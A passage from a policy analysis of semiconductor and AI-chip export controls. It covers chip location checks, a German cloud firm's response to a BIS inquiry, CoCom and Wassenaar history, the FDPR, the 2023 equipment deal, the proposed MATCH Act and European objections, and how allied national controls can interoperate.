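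The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area, but it doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring either under its other powers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process, which would have been a stronger protection.

A timed reply reveals only a rough location and doesn't require a shut-off function. Allies have more reason to worry about the software updates that would install the system, since a later update could add other functions. After losing access to Fable for 19 days, they will want more than a promise that this won't happen. Chatham House advises US-aligned countries to be careful about relying on AI technology they don't control for their security. Letting allied regulators run the landmark servers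 and inspect the software would help, provided they could also inspect updates before installation.

### A German cloud company gets a letter from BIS

Suppose a Frankfurt cloud company rents 1,500 H100s to a Munich software firm whose parent is in Hangzhou. The chips total about 23.7 million TPP, twice the American limit. BIS writes to the cloud company to ask who the customer is, who owns it, how many chips it uses, where they are, what it uses them for, and which engineers have accounts.

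BIS can't enforce that letter in Germany by itself, but it can restrict the company's future chip supplies, so the company will probably want to answer. The company may give BIS the two firms' names, the number of chips, the rental dates and the address of the data centre if its contract allows this. If the contract requires confidentiality, disclosing the usage figures could breach Germany's Trade Secrets Act, and the Data Act's conditions would then apply too. The simplest solution is to get the customer's consent, ideally through a clause in the original contract allowing disclosure to export-control authorities.

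The cloud company should leave out the engineers' names and login records, because BIS doesn't need them to tell whether the customer counts as Chinese. For personal data in the customer's files, the company is normally only a "processor" under the GDPR and must follow the customer's instructions unless EU or German law requires otherwise. If the contract allows, it can pass on the customer's own statement of how it uses the chips, but it shouldn't open the files to check.

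| Route to the United States | When it is available | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reply to BIS | At any time | Company-level facts, if contracts allow |
| BAFA, Germany's export-control office | When German or EU trade law gives BAFA a reason to ask | Records BAFA can lawfully collect and share |
| Mutual legal assistance | In a criminal investigation | Personal data and files, through German authorities |
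| CLOUD Act order | If the company is under US jurisdiction | Records and files, with a possible GDPR conflict |

The EU's legal assistance agreement with the United States also covers administrative agencies such as BIS when they investigate conduct with a view to prosecution or referral to prosecutors. A routine licensing question doesn't qualify. Similarly, BAFA can demand records only to check compliance with German and EU trade law. If German law doesn't control the rental, BAFA may have no grounds to ask for records.

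Germany's Foreign Trade Ordinance also forbids residents to make declarations that join a boycott of another country. The company's factual answers about one customer are unlikely to count as such a declaration, but a pledge to BIS never to serve Chinese companies might.

### Can companies reveal less?

BIS could learn what it needs without seeing most customers' records. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers track chip-hours and set warnings that trigger at fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at customers' data or code. Under the American rule, a data centre could limit its reports to cases where a Chinese-owned customer passes 12,000,000 TPP. BIS would then ask for that customer's identity, without learning who the data centre's other customers are.

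This works for a limit set for each data centre, but it would miss a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. To catch such a customer, operators would have to report smaller rentals to somebody who can add them up by parent company. Replacing the parent's name with a scrambled version of its registration number would do little to hide its identity, since anyone who knew the method could scramble every number in the company register and look for a match.

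A home regulator such as BAFA could add up the figures, check the operators' records and tell BIS only which customers had crossed a threshold. Operators would not have to send their whole customer lists to a foreign government, and BAFA could inspect their sites under German law. BIS would have to trust BAFA's checks, and the two governments would need an information-sharing agreement.

Chips that counted their own operations would reduce the need to trust operators' records, but Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Reporting through BAFA needs no new chips, but Germany would first have to pass a law requiring operators to report large rentals.

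## Do allies align better by agreement or under pressure?

Agreements among Western governments have brought in more suppliers and lasted longer than American pressure, but they took a long time to reach and were full of exceptions. Pressure has worked quickly on companies that couldn't do without US technology, though it failed in 1982, when allied governments told their companies to ignore it. Since 2022, agreement and pressure have been hard to separate, because allies have negotiated knowing what Washington could do if they refused.

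### What held CoCom together?

The longest-lived agreement was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies tried to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. By 1989 its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Their officials met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, such as computers, telecoms equipment and metalworking machines. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block another's sale of a listed item. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, describe CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement". It never became a treaty, because some governments didn't want to advertise that they were discriminating against the Soviet bloc.

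CoCom's members had little trade to lose by staying in, since the Warsaw Pact countries accounted for at most 10% of their total trade, and crises over Berlin and Cuba kept reminding them why they had joined. They also risked losing American aid under the Battle Act, a 1951 US law, if they sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, the United States mostly accepted its allies' wish for a short list of controlled goods, and Lind and Mastanduno judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s.

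Exceptions helped keep the group together but weakened the controls. A member could ask to sell a listed item if it had lost its military importance or the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes. During the détente of the 1970s, these requests rose to thousands a year. One American company, Bryant Grinder, got permission to sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, and the sale probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As the United States asked for more exceptions, other members did too.

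The best-known breach began in the same way. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine turned down Soviet requests for computer-controlled milling machines until it learned that French firms were already selling the Soviets similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. Toshiba and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, then supplied the machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. American analysts discovered the propellers in 1987. French officials said that their own machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". As in the assurance game, doubts about one member's compliance were enough to spread violations to another.

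Congress punished the two companies, barring imports from Toshiba Machine for three years, and Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports. Pressure worked in this case, but Washington was enforcing a rule that Japan had already accepted.

The Soviets obtained much of their Western technology in ways that didn't depend on allied governments, so no voting rule in Paris could have stopped them. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence services had acquired about three-quarters of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The KGB had about a thousand agents working on this in the early 1980s.

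Estimates of what CoCom achieved vary. In 1978 the former head of the Pentagon's export-control effort credited controls with contributing to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the US lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 in the mid-1980s. Neither figure isolates CoCom's effect, since the Soviet economy was also bad at turning foreign technology into products. But a delay of a few years, over four decades, would be a useful result for an agreement that reduced its members' trade so little.

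### Why did pressure fail in 1982?

In the early 1980s, European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from taking part. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American designs under licence. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) now applies to foreign factories in much the same way.

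European governments were furious. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." France's foreign minister spoke of economic warfare against allies. The governments told their companies to fulfil their contracts, and the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union. Reagan lifted the embargo in November, five months after extending it.

Washington had chosen a poor case for pressure. CoCom's rules allowed exports of ordinary oil and gas equipment, so the Europeans were breaking no promise, and they wanted the gas. Their manufacturers already had the American designs. ASML is in a weaker position because it needs a continuing supply of American components. If the Dutch government told ASML to defy Washington, the government could not replace those parts.

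### Do the lessons of CoCom hold for China?

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom: lists of controlled goods grow, controlled goods leak, and controls set allies against each other. They expect all three problems to be worse with China.

They attribute the growth to three causes: civilian technology is also useful to armies, governments use export controls whenever they need to respond to a crisis, and politicians compete to look tough. During the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. American controls on China grew in a similar way in 2023 and 2024.

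But controls don't always expand. Washington accepted a short CoCom list for a decade, and since 2025 the United States has allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200 to China. Trade talks with Beijing now work against the pressures to expand controls. Allies and their companies may find these reversals harder to cope with than steady expansion. During the Cold War, American and foreign companies complained that Washington's "light switch" diplomacy made it hard to sign contracts, while allied governments objected that Washington was trying to turn CoCom into a political instrument.

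The second lesson, that controls leak, fits the smuggling figures well. Lind and Mastanduno add that China makes much better use of what it gets than the Soviet Union did. Managers at one Soviet chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve, specifying how many turns to give it, in which direction and with how many hands. Chinese solar panel and battery companies, by contrast, started with foreign technology and have come to dominate their industries.

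Their further suggestion that controls may speed China up is much less well supported. They cite DeepSeek's efficient models and a 2023 Huawei phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's largest foundry. These examples show that China advanced under the controls, but not that it would have advanced more slowly without them. SMIC also succeeded partly because of a gap in the controls, so its example could be used to argue for tighter equipment controls. It couldn't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it bought more of the older deep ultraviolet ones and used them to make 7- and 5-nanometre chips.

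The third lesson has the best support. The Soviet Union threatened CoCom's members directly and bought little from them, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The suppliers also have no committee in which they all decide together. The quarrel of late 2026 over American equipment controls is the kind Lind and Mastanduno predicted. So far, though, such quarrels have made cooperation harder without ending it. The Netherlands objected to American restrictions in 2023 but introduced its own that year.

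Lind and Mastanduno advise Washington to keep its list short, avoid imposing its rules on allied companies and resist calls for a new CoCom. They fear that a formal group aimed at China would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides, and that some would decline to join. This is a good objection to a public alliance against China, but it is less convincing against joint decisions in general, because their own study blames the current system of separate deals for the delays that let Chinese companies stockpile.

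### How did Wassenaar turn the veto round?

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia and several other former members of the Soviet bloc. It has a common control list but names no target country. Each government decides for itself whether to license a sale, and members mainly exchange information about what they have exported. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are on the Wassenaar list, but the listing doesn't oblige the Netherlands to refuse licenses to export them to China.

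Any CoCom member could block a sale by another member. Wassenaar members have no such veto, but any one of them can block a new control, because adding items to the list requires consensus. CoCom also needed unanimity to lengthen its list, but none of its members was a target of the controls. Russia, a Wassenaar member, has obstructed updates to the list since its relations with the West broke down. Lind and Mastanduno add that Russia has used the information members share to gather intelligence.

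The older entries on Wassenaar's control list still help, but its members can't adopt joint controls on new chipmaking technology if Russia opposes them, so the countries that make the equipment have had to negotiate with each other directly.

### What has the FDPR made allied companies do?

In May 2020, the United States widened the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) against Huawei. TSMC couldn't run its factories without American equipment, so it stopped supplying Huawei that September. The United States cut off one of TSMC's largest customers in about four months, without a new law in Taiwan.

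Huawei lost access to the best foundry in the world and took about three years to release a phone with a comparable class of chip, made by SMIC. Lind and Mastanduno describe that phone as containing no US technology. That can be true only of the phone's parts, since SMIC's factories use American machines. The rule delayed Huawei but also gave it and SMIC a strong reason to work together.

Few companies can escape such a rule. Emily Kilcrease, an American export-control specialist whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, says that virtually no chip can be made without some American equipment or design software. Pressure on a foundry works for that reason and because the foundry has other customers. Such pressure is much harder to use against an ally's whole equipment industry, because American chipmakers need its products.

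### The 2023 deal on chipmaking equipment

The United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 without waiting for the other main suppliers. American companies immediately lost sales that Dutch and Japanese competitors could still make. In early 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished understanding, which each then implemented under its own law.

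| Government | What it controlled | In force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Equipment for advanced chips, and Americans' help to the factories making them | October 2022 |
| Japan | 23 types of equipment, used at several stages of chipmaking | July 2023 |
| Netherlands | The more advanced immersion lithography machines | September 2023 |

Immersion machines are deep ultraviolet lithography machines that print finer patterns by putting a film of water between the lens and the silicon. They are the best lithography machines China can buy.

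The Japanese rules came about nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch rules about eleven. Lind and Mastanduno say Chinese companies stockpiled deep ultraviolet machines and chemicals between the American and allied announcements. This stockpiling helps to explain the jump in China's equipment imports that summer. A lithography machine can work for many years, so aligning the rules later doesn't undo those purchases.

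A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands accepted limits only "under significant duress", with American extraterritorial controls as "hammers in the background". That is one anonymous American's account, and the Dutch had security worries of their own. But Washington was open about the threat, telling allies in 2024 that it was considering its most severe trade restrictions if ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest equipment maker, kept giving China access to advanced technology.

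The United States also applied a milder form of pressure in October 2023, when it claimed jurisdiction over some older ASML immersion machines, however little American content they had, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. The Dutch government added those machines to its own control list in September 2024 and so took over the licensing decisions from the United States. When the United States widened the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) for chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan.

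The two allies have therefore stayed in the arrangement for more than three years and tightened their controls several times. A threat that was never carried out seems to have helped, partly because Washington left the allies a way to avoid it. The main weaknesses are that the national control lists still differ and that the allies can approve sales Washington would refuse.

### What would the MATCH Act do?

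The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would replace the background threat with a deadline. The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the version that members introduced on 2 April, sets this timetable:

| Time after the bill becomes law | What the US government must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Start talks with the allies that make the equipment |
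| 60 days | List the equipment and the Chinese factories that the controls cover |
| 90 days | Brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives |
| 150 days | Certify that all the allies have matched the controls, or name those that haven't |
| Up to 240 days | Make that decision, if officials use a one-time extension |
| 5 years | Stop applying the act, which then expires |

To pass the 150-day test, each ally must stop sales of the listed equipment to all of China and to other "countries of concern". It must also require a licence for a much wider range of goods and services going to certain Chinese factories, and refuse those licences. An ally can pass with different rules if they have "the same practical effect".

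The list covers equipment that China can't make in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. It must include all immersion lithography machines, whatever their performance, and several types of etching and deposition equipment. The bill exempts existing factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

If an ally fails the test, the US government must apply its own controls to that country's machines. It can claim jurisdiction over the whole machine or restrict what buyers may do with the American components inside it. It must also require a licence to service machines at the listed factories and refuse to grant one. Servicing includes repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. Lithography machines need constant maintenance, so this provision would affect machines that China already owns.

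An ally that later adopts matching controls can get the American ones removed. If Washington decides that the ally has since weakened its rules, it must restore the American controls within 60 days. To use the 90-day extension, officials must certify that an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and explain how they are preventing stockpiling in the meantime.

### How close is it to becoming law?

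The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April, and 19 Republicans and 9 Democrats have co-sponsored it (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). In July its supporters moved to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill, together with the Chip Security Act and a bill on AI chip sales. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

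Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to pass. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, and the House published its own draft the same day. Stan (2026) reports in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* that the drafts have identical wording on export controls. Both keep the 150-day deadline, the licence requirement for servicing, the exemption for foreign-owned factories and the five-year limit. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the three chip measures gained momentum after the revelations about Nvidia and Megaspeed.

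As of 9 December, the House could have voted on the MATCH Act within days. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had flown to Washington to lobby against the bill, but he put its chance of passing at 90%, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerdsma sees 90% chance of US MATCH Act* (2026).

### The sponsors' case

The MATCH Act's sponsors want to stop China from buying equipment it can't build itself, whether from American or allied companies, as they explain in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. Only a few countries make this equipment, so together they could cut off nearly all of the supply. But if one country keeps selling, American companies lose business and China still gets the machines. Michael Baumgartner, the House sponsor, calls such gaps "back doors", MeriTalk reports.

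The bill's sponsors also think controls on individual factories are too easy to evade. A Chinese company can buy a machine for a factory that makes simple chips and later move it to one that makes advanced chips. They would therefore restrict whole companies, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. It is easier for an inspector to check who bought a machine than to predict what the buyer will do with it in three years.

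The deadline is a response to 2023, when talks without one gave Chinese companies most of a year to stockpile. Allies had little reason to hurry while their companies were making the sales. American companies would also face the wider controls by day 150, so Dutch and Japanese companies would not lose sales to American competitors.

A statute could even make the United States a more reliable partner. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* contrasts the current rules, which an administration can change at will, with controls written into law. Its description of the latter as "almost immutable" is too strong, since the act expires after five years. Still, an ally that fears being left to maintain its controls alone would have more reason to trust a law than a policy that Washington may trade away at the next summit. The proposed limits on AI chip sales in the same defence bill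 would strengthen this argument by requiring the Commerce Department to refuse licences for sales of the most powerful chips to Chinese companies. That would partly answer the complaint that the H200 sales undercut Dutch controls.

### The European objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to being overruled. Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that opposing the bill was "a matter of national interest" (Xinhua, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given the existing agreements (ABC News, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban*, 2026). Members of the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink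 MATCH Act*, 2026). ASML warned them that the bill might provoke Chinese retaliation.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has its own industry to protect, since ASML buys its optics from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf. Zeiss said the measures would put a disproportionate burden on European companies and could disrupt chip supply chains. France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, was more cautious and said his government was worried and would see what Congress decided.

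Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). He offered closer coordination on an equal footing and said that European controls had no leakage. That may be fair if leakage means illegal exports, but the bill's sponsors object to sales that European governments have approved, so better enforcement wouldn't satisfy them.

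The economic objection is harder to assess. One Dutch member of parliament called the bill "disastrous" for ASML. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated €5–7 billion, or 15–21% of ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion, but thought ASML could redirect most of that demand to other customers. If so, the bill would cost ASML much less during the current boom than in a slump. Chinese retaliation could still make it expensive for the Netherlands, and smaller suppliers may not have other customers waiting.

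### What could Europe do about it?

European governments have mostly tried to stop the bill before it passes. The Dutch government's priority was to have it removed from the defence bill, and ten members of the Dutch parliament wanted the European Commission to publicly reject its extraterritorial provisions. Sjoerdsma said that if the bill passes anyway, the Dutch will ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

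Under the April text, that request would leave officials little discretion over issuing the controls, because they "shall" issue them if an ally fails the test. They would have more discretion in deciding whether an ally has passed. The Netherlands already requires licences for immersion machines, so officials could decide that a promise to refuse more applications has the same practical effect. They could not easily accept the present policy, under which ASML still makes approved sales to China.

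The EU has stronger tools. Its 1996 blocking statute can forbid European companies to obey listed foreign laws, and its Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 allows tariffs and other restrictions on countries that use trade to force a change of policy. Xinhua's account of the ministers' meeting mentions neither. A blocking order would force ASML to disobey either the EU or the United States, and losing American parts would hurt it far more than losing its Chinese customers. Europe's most powerful threat would be to withhold ASML's machines from American chipmakers, but that would also hurt ASML.

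### Which works better?

| Case | Suppliers that took part | How long it held | What leaked | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | 17 countries by 1989 | 45 years | Stolen technology, exceptions, illegal sales | Some lost trade, repeated disputes |
| Pipeline ban, 1982 | No European government | 5 months | Nearly everything | A crisis in NATO |
| Wassenaar, since 1996 | 42 countries | Still running | Anything a member chooses to license | Little, because it demands little |
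| FDPR against Huawei, since 2020 | TSMC and other foundries | Still in force | Chips from SMIC after three years | TSMC lost a major customer |
| Equipment deal, since 2023 | Netherlands, Japan | Over three years | Early purchases, approved sales | Lost Chinese sales |
| MATCH Act | None yet | Not yet law | Possible purchases before the deadline | Perhaps €5–7 billion of ASML's sales |

The number of members is a poor guide to how well these arrangements worked. Wassenaar has the most members and restricts the least. The equipment deal has only three, but they make most of the important chipmaking machines. Pressure worked on TSMC because it depended on American equipment and its government didn't resist, whereas several governments were willing to defend their companies against the pipeline ban.

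The MATCH Act would be quicker than the 2023 deal only if the time is counted from the day it is signed. If the president signs it on 31 December 2026, the 150 days end on 30 May 2027, or on 28 August with the extension. But Chinese companies have been able to read the bill since April 2026, so they would have had about 14 to 17 months to stockpile, compared with 9 to 11 in 2023. A rule that BIS issued without warning would close the gap much faster, but it would leave no time for the allies to agree.

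The bill would remove an ally's main reason for not adopting the controls, which is that its companies can keep selling. ASML would lose the sales whether the Dutch government adopted the controls or Washington imposed them. But for the same reason, the Dutch would gain little by adopting them within the deadline. They would keep control over licensing, which they value, but would have to answer to Beijing for the ban. A government that fears Chinese retaliation may prefer to object loudly and let Washington act. The United States would then have to enforce the controls without much help from Dutch customs officers and investigators.

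Companies might escape US controls by removing American technology from their products. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where US controls encouraged foreign manufacturers to avoid American parts. American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005. Other causes, including stronger European competitors, may have contributed, but the fall is large enough to worry American suppliers.

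Chipmaking equipment is harder to redesign. ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, and although a Japanese company sells alternatives for deep ultraviolet machines, replacing one part wouldn't be enough. Under the April text, US jurisdiction can extend to any machine containing a chip that was presumably designed or produced with American technology, which describes almost every chip. To avoid US jurisdiction, a manufacturer would need electronics from a supply chain that uses no American equipment or design software. China is the only country with a strong reason to build such a supply chain soon.

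Pressure can therefore close this gap faster than ASML or Tokyo Electron can design American parts out of their machines, and that will probably hold for the whole five years of the act. The damage to American suppliers would come later, and in products that are easier to replace. An equipment maker choosing between two equally good pumps or sensors in 2027 has a reason to pick the one that isn't American, even if the choice has no immediate legal effect. If many companies do this, the next American threat will be weaker.

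The 2023 deal had fewer of these drawbacks because Washington kept the threat in reserve and let allies replace American controls with their own. A further agreement should be possible because there are only two or three suppliers of the most important machines. It would have to take effect on the same day in each country, and Washington would have to offer something in return for the lost sales. The MATCH Act requires officials to tell Congress about possible incentives after 90 days, but the April text provides no money for them.

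## How can different national laws work as one control?

National laws can differ a good deal and still work as one control, provided they block the same sales. Dutch and American officials use different laws to refuse export licences to ASML and to Applied Materials, a Californian equipment maker, but either refusal keeps a machine from a Chinese chipmaker.

Rules are interoperable when each country keeps its own law, every law meets a common minimum, and each country recognises the others' decisions. Countries usually do this through equivalence, in which one government accepts another's different rule as good enough to replace its own licence requirement.

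### What has to match?

A barred buyer looks for differences that turn a refusal into an approval. Other differences don't help it.

| Part of the rule | Must it match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Items and thresholds | Yes | The buyer orders whatever is legal somewhere |
| Ownership test | Yes | The buyer sets up a company that passes the loosest test |
| Remote access | Yes | The buyer rents where it can't buy |
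| Refusals | Yes | The buyer takes a refused order to the next country |
| Legal basis | No | A trade law and a security law can forbid the same sale |
| Penalties | Roughly | A small fine is only a cost of business |
| Agency | No | Partners only need to know whom to call |
| Privacy safeguards | No | Company-level facts are usually enough |

Suppose one ally controls chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and another controls only those with 8,000 or more. A buyer can then get a chip with a TPP of 7,000 from the second country, so the stricter threshold achieves little. Differences in ownership tests create the same gap, because a firm that several Chinese companies own jointly can avoid controls that cover only firms with a Chinese parent.

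Penalties can differ between countries, but only within limits. Smugglers' mark-ups can run to tens of millions of dollars, so a maximum fine of $1 million would barely affect the trade.

Recognising a partner's refusals is safer than recognising its approvals. If Japan agrees to block sales that the Netherlands has refused, the joint control gets tighter, but if it agrees to allow whatever the Netherlands has approved, any gap in Dutch law becomes a gap in Japanese law. Equivalence means recognising approvals, so it makes sense only where the partner's rule already meets the minimum.

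### How do governments recognise one another's controls now?

The EU has gone furthest in coordinating refusals of export licences. Under its dual-use regulation, a member state that receives an export application must check whether another member has refused an essentially identical one and, if so, consult that member before deciding. It may still approve the sale, but it must explain its decision to the other members. Article 10 also lets one member use another's national list. For example, Germany can require a licence for a machine that only the Netherlands has listed, if German officials tell the exporter that the machine may threaten public security. Neither provision forces a government to refuse a sale, but both ensure that it knows what its neighbour decided, and the three governments in the 2023 equipment deal have not publicly promised as much.

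The closest American model is License Exception IEC (for "implemented export controls"), which BIS created in September 2024. BIS had just imposed a worldwide licence requirement on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and the technology for making the newest kind of transistor. The exception lifts that requirement for countries that have written equivalent controls into their own law. BIS keeps a public table showing which countries qualify for which items, and Britain and Japan were among the first on it. An American company can ship a listed quantum computer to a laboratory in Oxford without a licence, but needs one to ship it to a country without equivalent controls.

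The table applies item by item, so a country can't get the exception for quantum computers by controlling etching machines. Each government that adopts its own rule also gets something its companies want. But BIS alone decides what counts as equivalent, and the exception covers trade among allies without obliging any of them to refuse a sale to China.

In December 2024, BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking machines but exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and the rest of the EU apart from Cyprus and Malta. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Israel and Malaysia were not exempt. A Korean company exporting a covered machine to China could therefore need an American licence, while a Dutch competitor was subject only to Dutch controls.

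This exemption applies to the whole country, whether or not the country controls the particular machine. That matters little for Portugal, which doesn't make such machines, but it would matter a great deal if a manufacturer moved production from Korea to an exempt country with a weak control list.

### What did the AI Diffusion Rule offer governments?

Six weeks later BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule with a different list of favoured countries. South Korea and Taiwan were now among the 18 in the top tier, alongside Japan, the Netherlands, Britain and Germany. Seventeen of the 33 countries exempt from the equipment rule, including Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, were left out of the top tier. The difference made some sense, because a country can be a safe place for data centres without controlling chipmaking machines. But governments trying to work out what Washington wanted from them had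 two different lists to go by.

| Tier | Countries | Access to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close partners | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world | Quotas |
| 3 | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Presumption of denial |

Each country in the second tier had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year per buyer didn't count towards it. Companies with approved security could exceed the quota. An approved company from the top tier could put up to a quarter of its computing power outside that tier, but no more than 7% in any one country. A cloud company with a million chips could therefore have placed 250,000 in the second tier, spread over at least four countries.

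A second-tier country could also double its quota, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving Washington assurances on export controls and technology security. Its government would have received the extra 50,000 chips in return for aligning its rules with a common minimum.

When the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, it said the requirements would have burdened American companies and that the tiers had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The UAE, India and Singapore did object to the idea that Washington had to keep them at least a generation behind the frontier, according to Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026).

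The EU had its own complaint, because only ten of its 27 members were in the top tier. A company moving servers from Berlin to Warsaw would have used up part of Poland's quota, even though the EU is supposed to be a single market.

The rule never operated, so nobody knows how many governments would have given the assurances. But its design had two avoidable faults. The United States sorted countries before negotiating with them, and it never published terms on which a second-tier country could reach the first tier. Under License Exception IEC, by contrast, a government knows what it has to do to be added to the table of eligible countries.

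### What happened when the coalition against Russia shared a list?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States applied new foreign direct product rules to exports to Russia. It exempted 32 countries that had promised substantially similar controls of their own. South Korea wasn't among them, so its companies faced American licensing for some of their exports. Within about two weeks, Seoul had promised matching controls and Washington had added it to the list. This is the quickest case of an exemption inducing a country to match American controls, though Seoul had other reasons to oppose the invasion and little trade with Russia to lose.

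About 40 governments eventually joined the coalition. In 2023 the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan drew up a list of the goods Russia most needed for its weapons, starting with the integrated circuits in missiles and drones. They defined the goods by the six-digit codes used by customs officers everywhere. The list grew from 38 codes in May 2023 to 50 in February 2024.

A shared list did not stop the trade. The KSE Institute, a research group in Kyiv, found in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) that Russia imported $8.8 billion of these goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the controls. Many came through mainland China and Hong Kong, which weren't in the coalition. Some had Western brands but were made in Asia, where the brand owner's government had little power.

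According to the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, the prices China charged Russia for controlled goods rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. Relative to what other customers paid, Russia's prices rose by about 72% (1.87 / 1.09). A fixed budget would buy about 42% fewer goods than if prices had risen by only 9%. Import figures in dollars therefore understate what the controls achieved, because Russia was paying more for each part.

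AI servers should be easier to control than the parts on the Russian list. A chip for a drone may cost a few dollars and fit in an envelope, and distributors sell millions of them. A server with eight AI chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, needs a data centre, and comes from one of far fewer suppliers. But customs codes work less well for AI, since an AI server can have the same code as an ordinary one. To tell them apart, allies would have to add a detail to export declarations, such as the chip's model number or TPP.

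The coalition also found a simple way to treat its members differently from other countries. Since March 2024, EU exporters of certain goods have had to include a ban on re-export to Russia in their contracts, except when selling to partner countries such as the United States, Japan and South Korea. The EU trusts those governments to stop onward sales under their own laws. A similar clause for AI chips would limit the paperwork to sales to countries outside the agreement, where most known diversion has taken place.

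### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The newest candidate for a shared framework is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to coordinate the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. The Elcano Royal Institute describes it as a declaration of intent that creates no new instruments and changes no existing agreement. The Atlantic Council says its members seem to have been chosen for what they can supply: chipmaking in Japan and South Korea, minerals in Australia, and capital and energy in the Gulf.

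Pax Silica's membership grew quickly in June 2026. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration in Washington in the same week that his government was lobbying there against the MATCH Act. The EU joined two days later. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, put the expected total at 24 members. The European Commission said the declaration was a political statement and not legally binding, which helps to explain how the Dutch government could sign it while opposing Washington's plans for ASML.

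On 15 November 2026 ten members also signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) interprets the timing as a message to Beijing, since Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet four days later.

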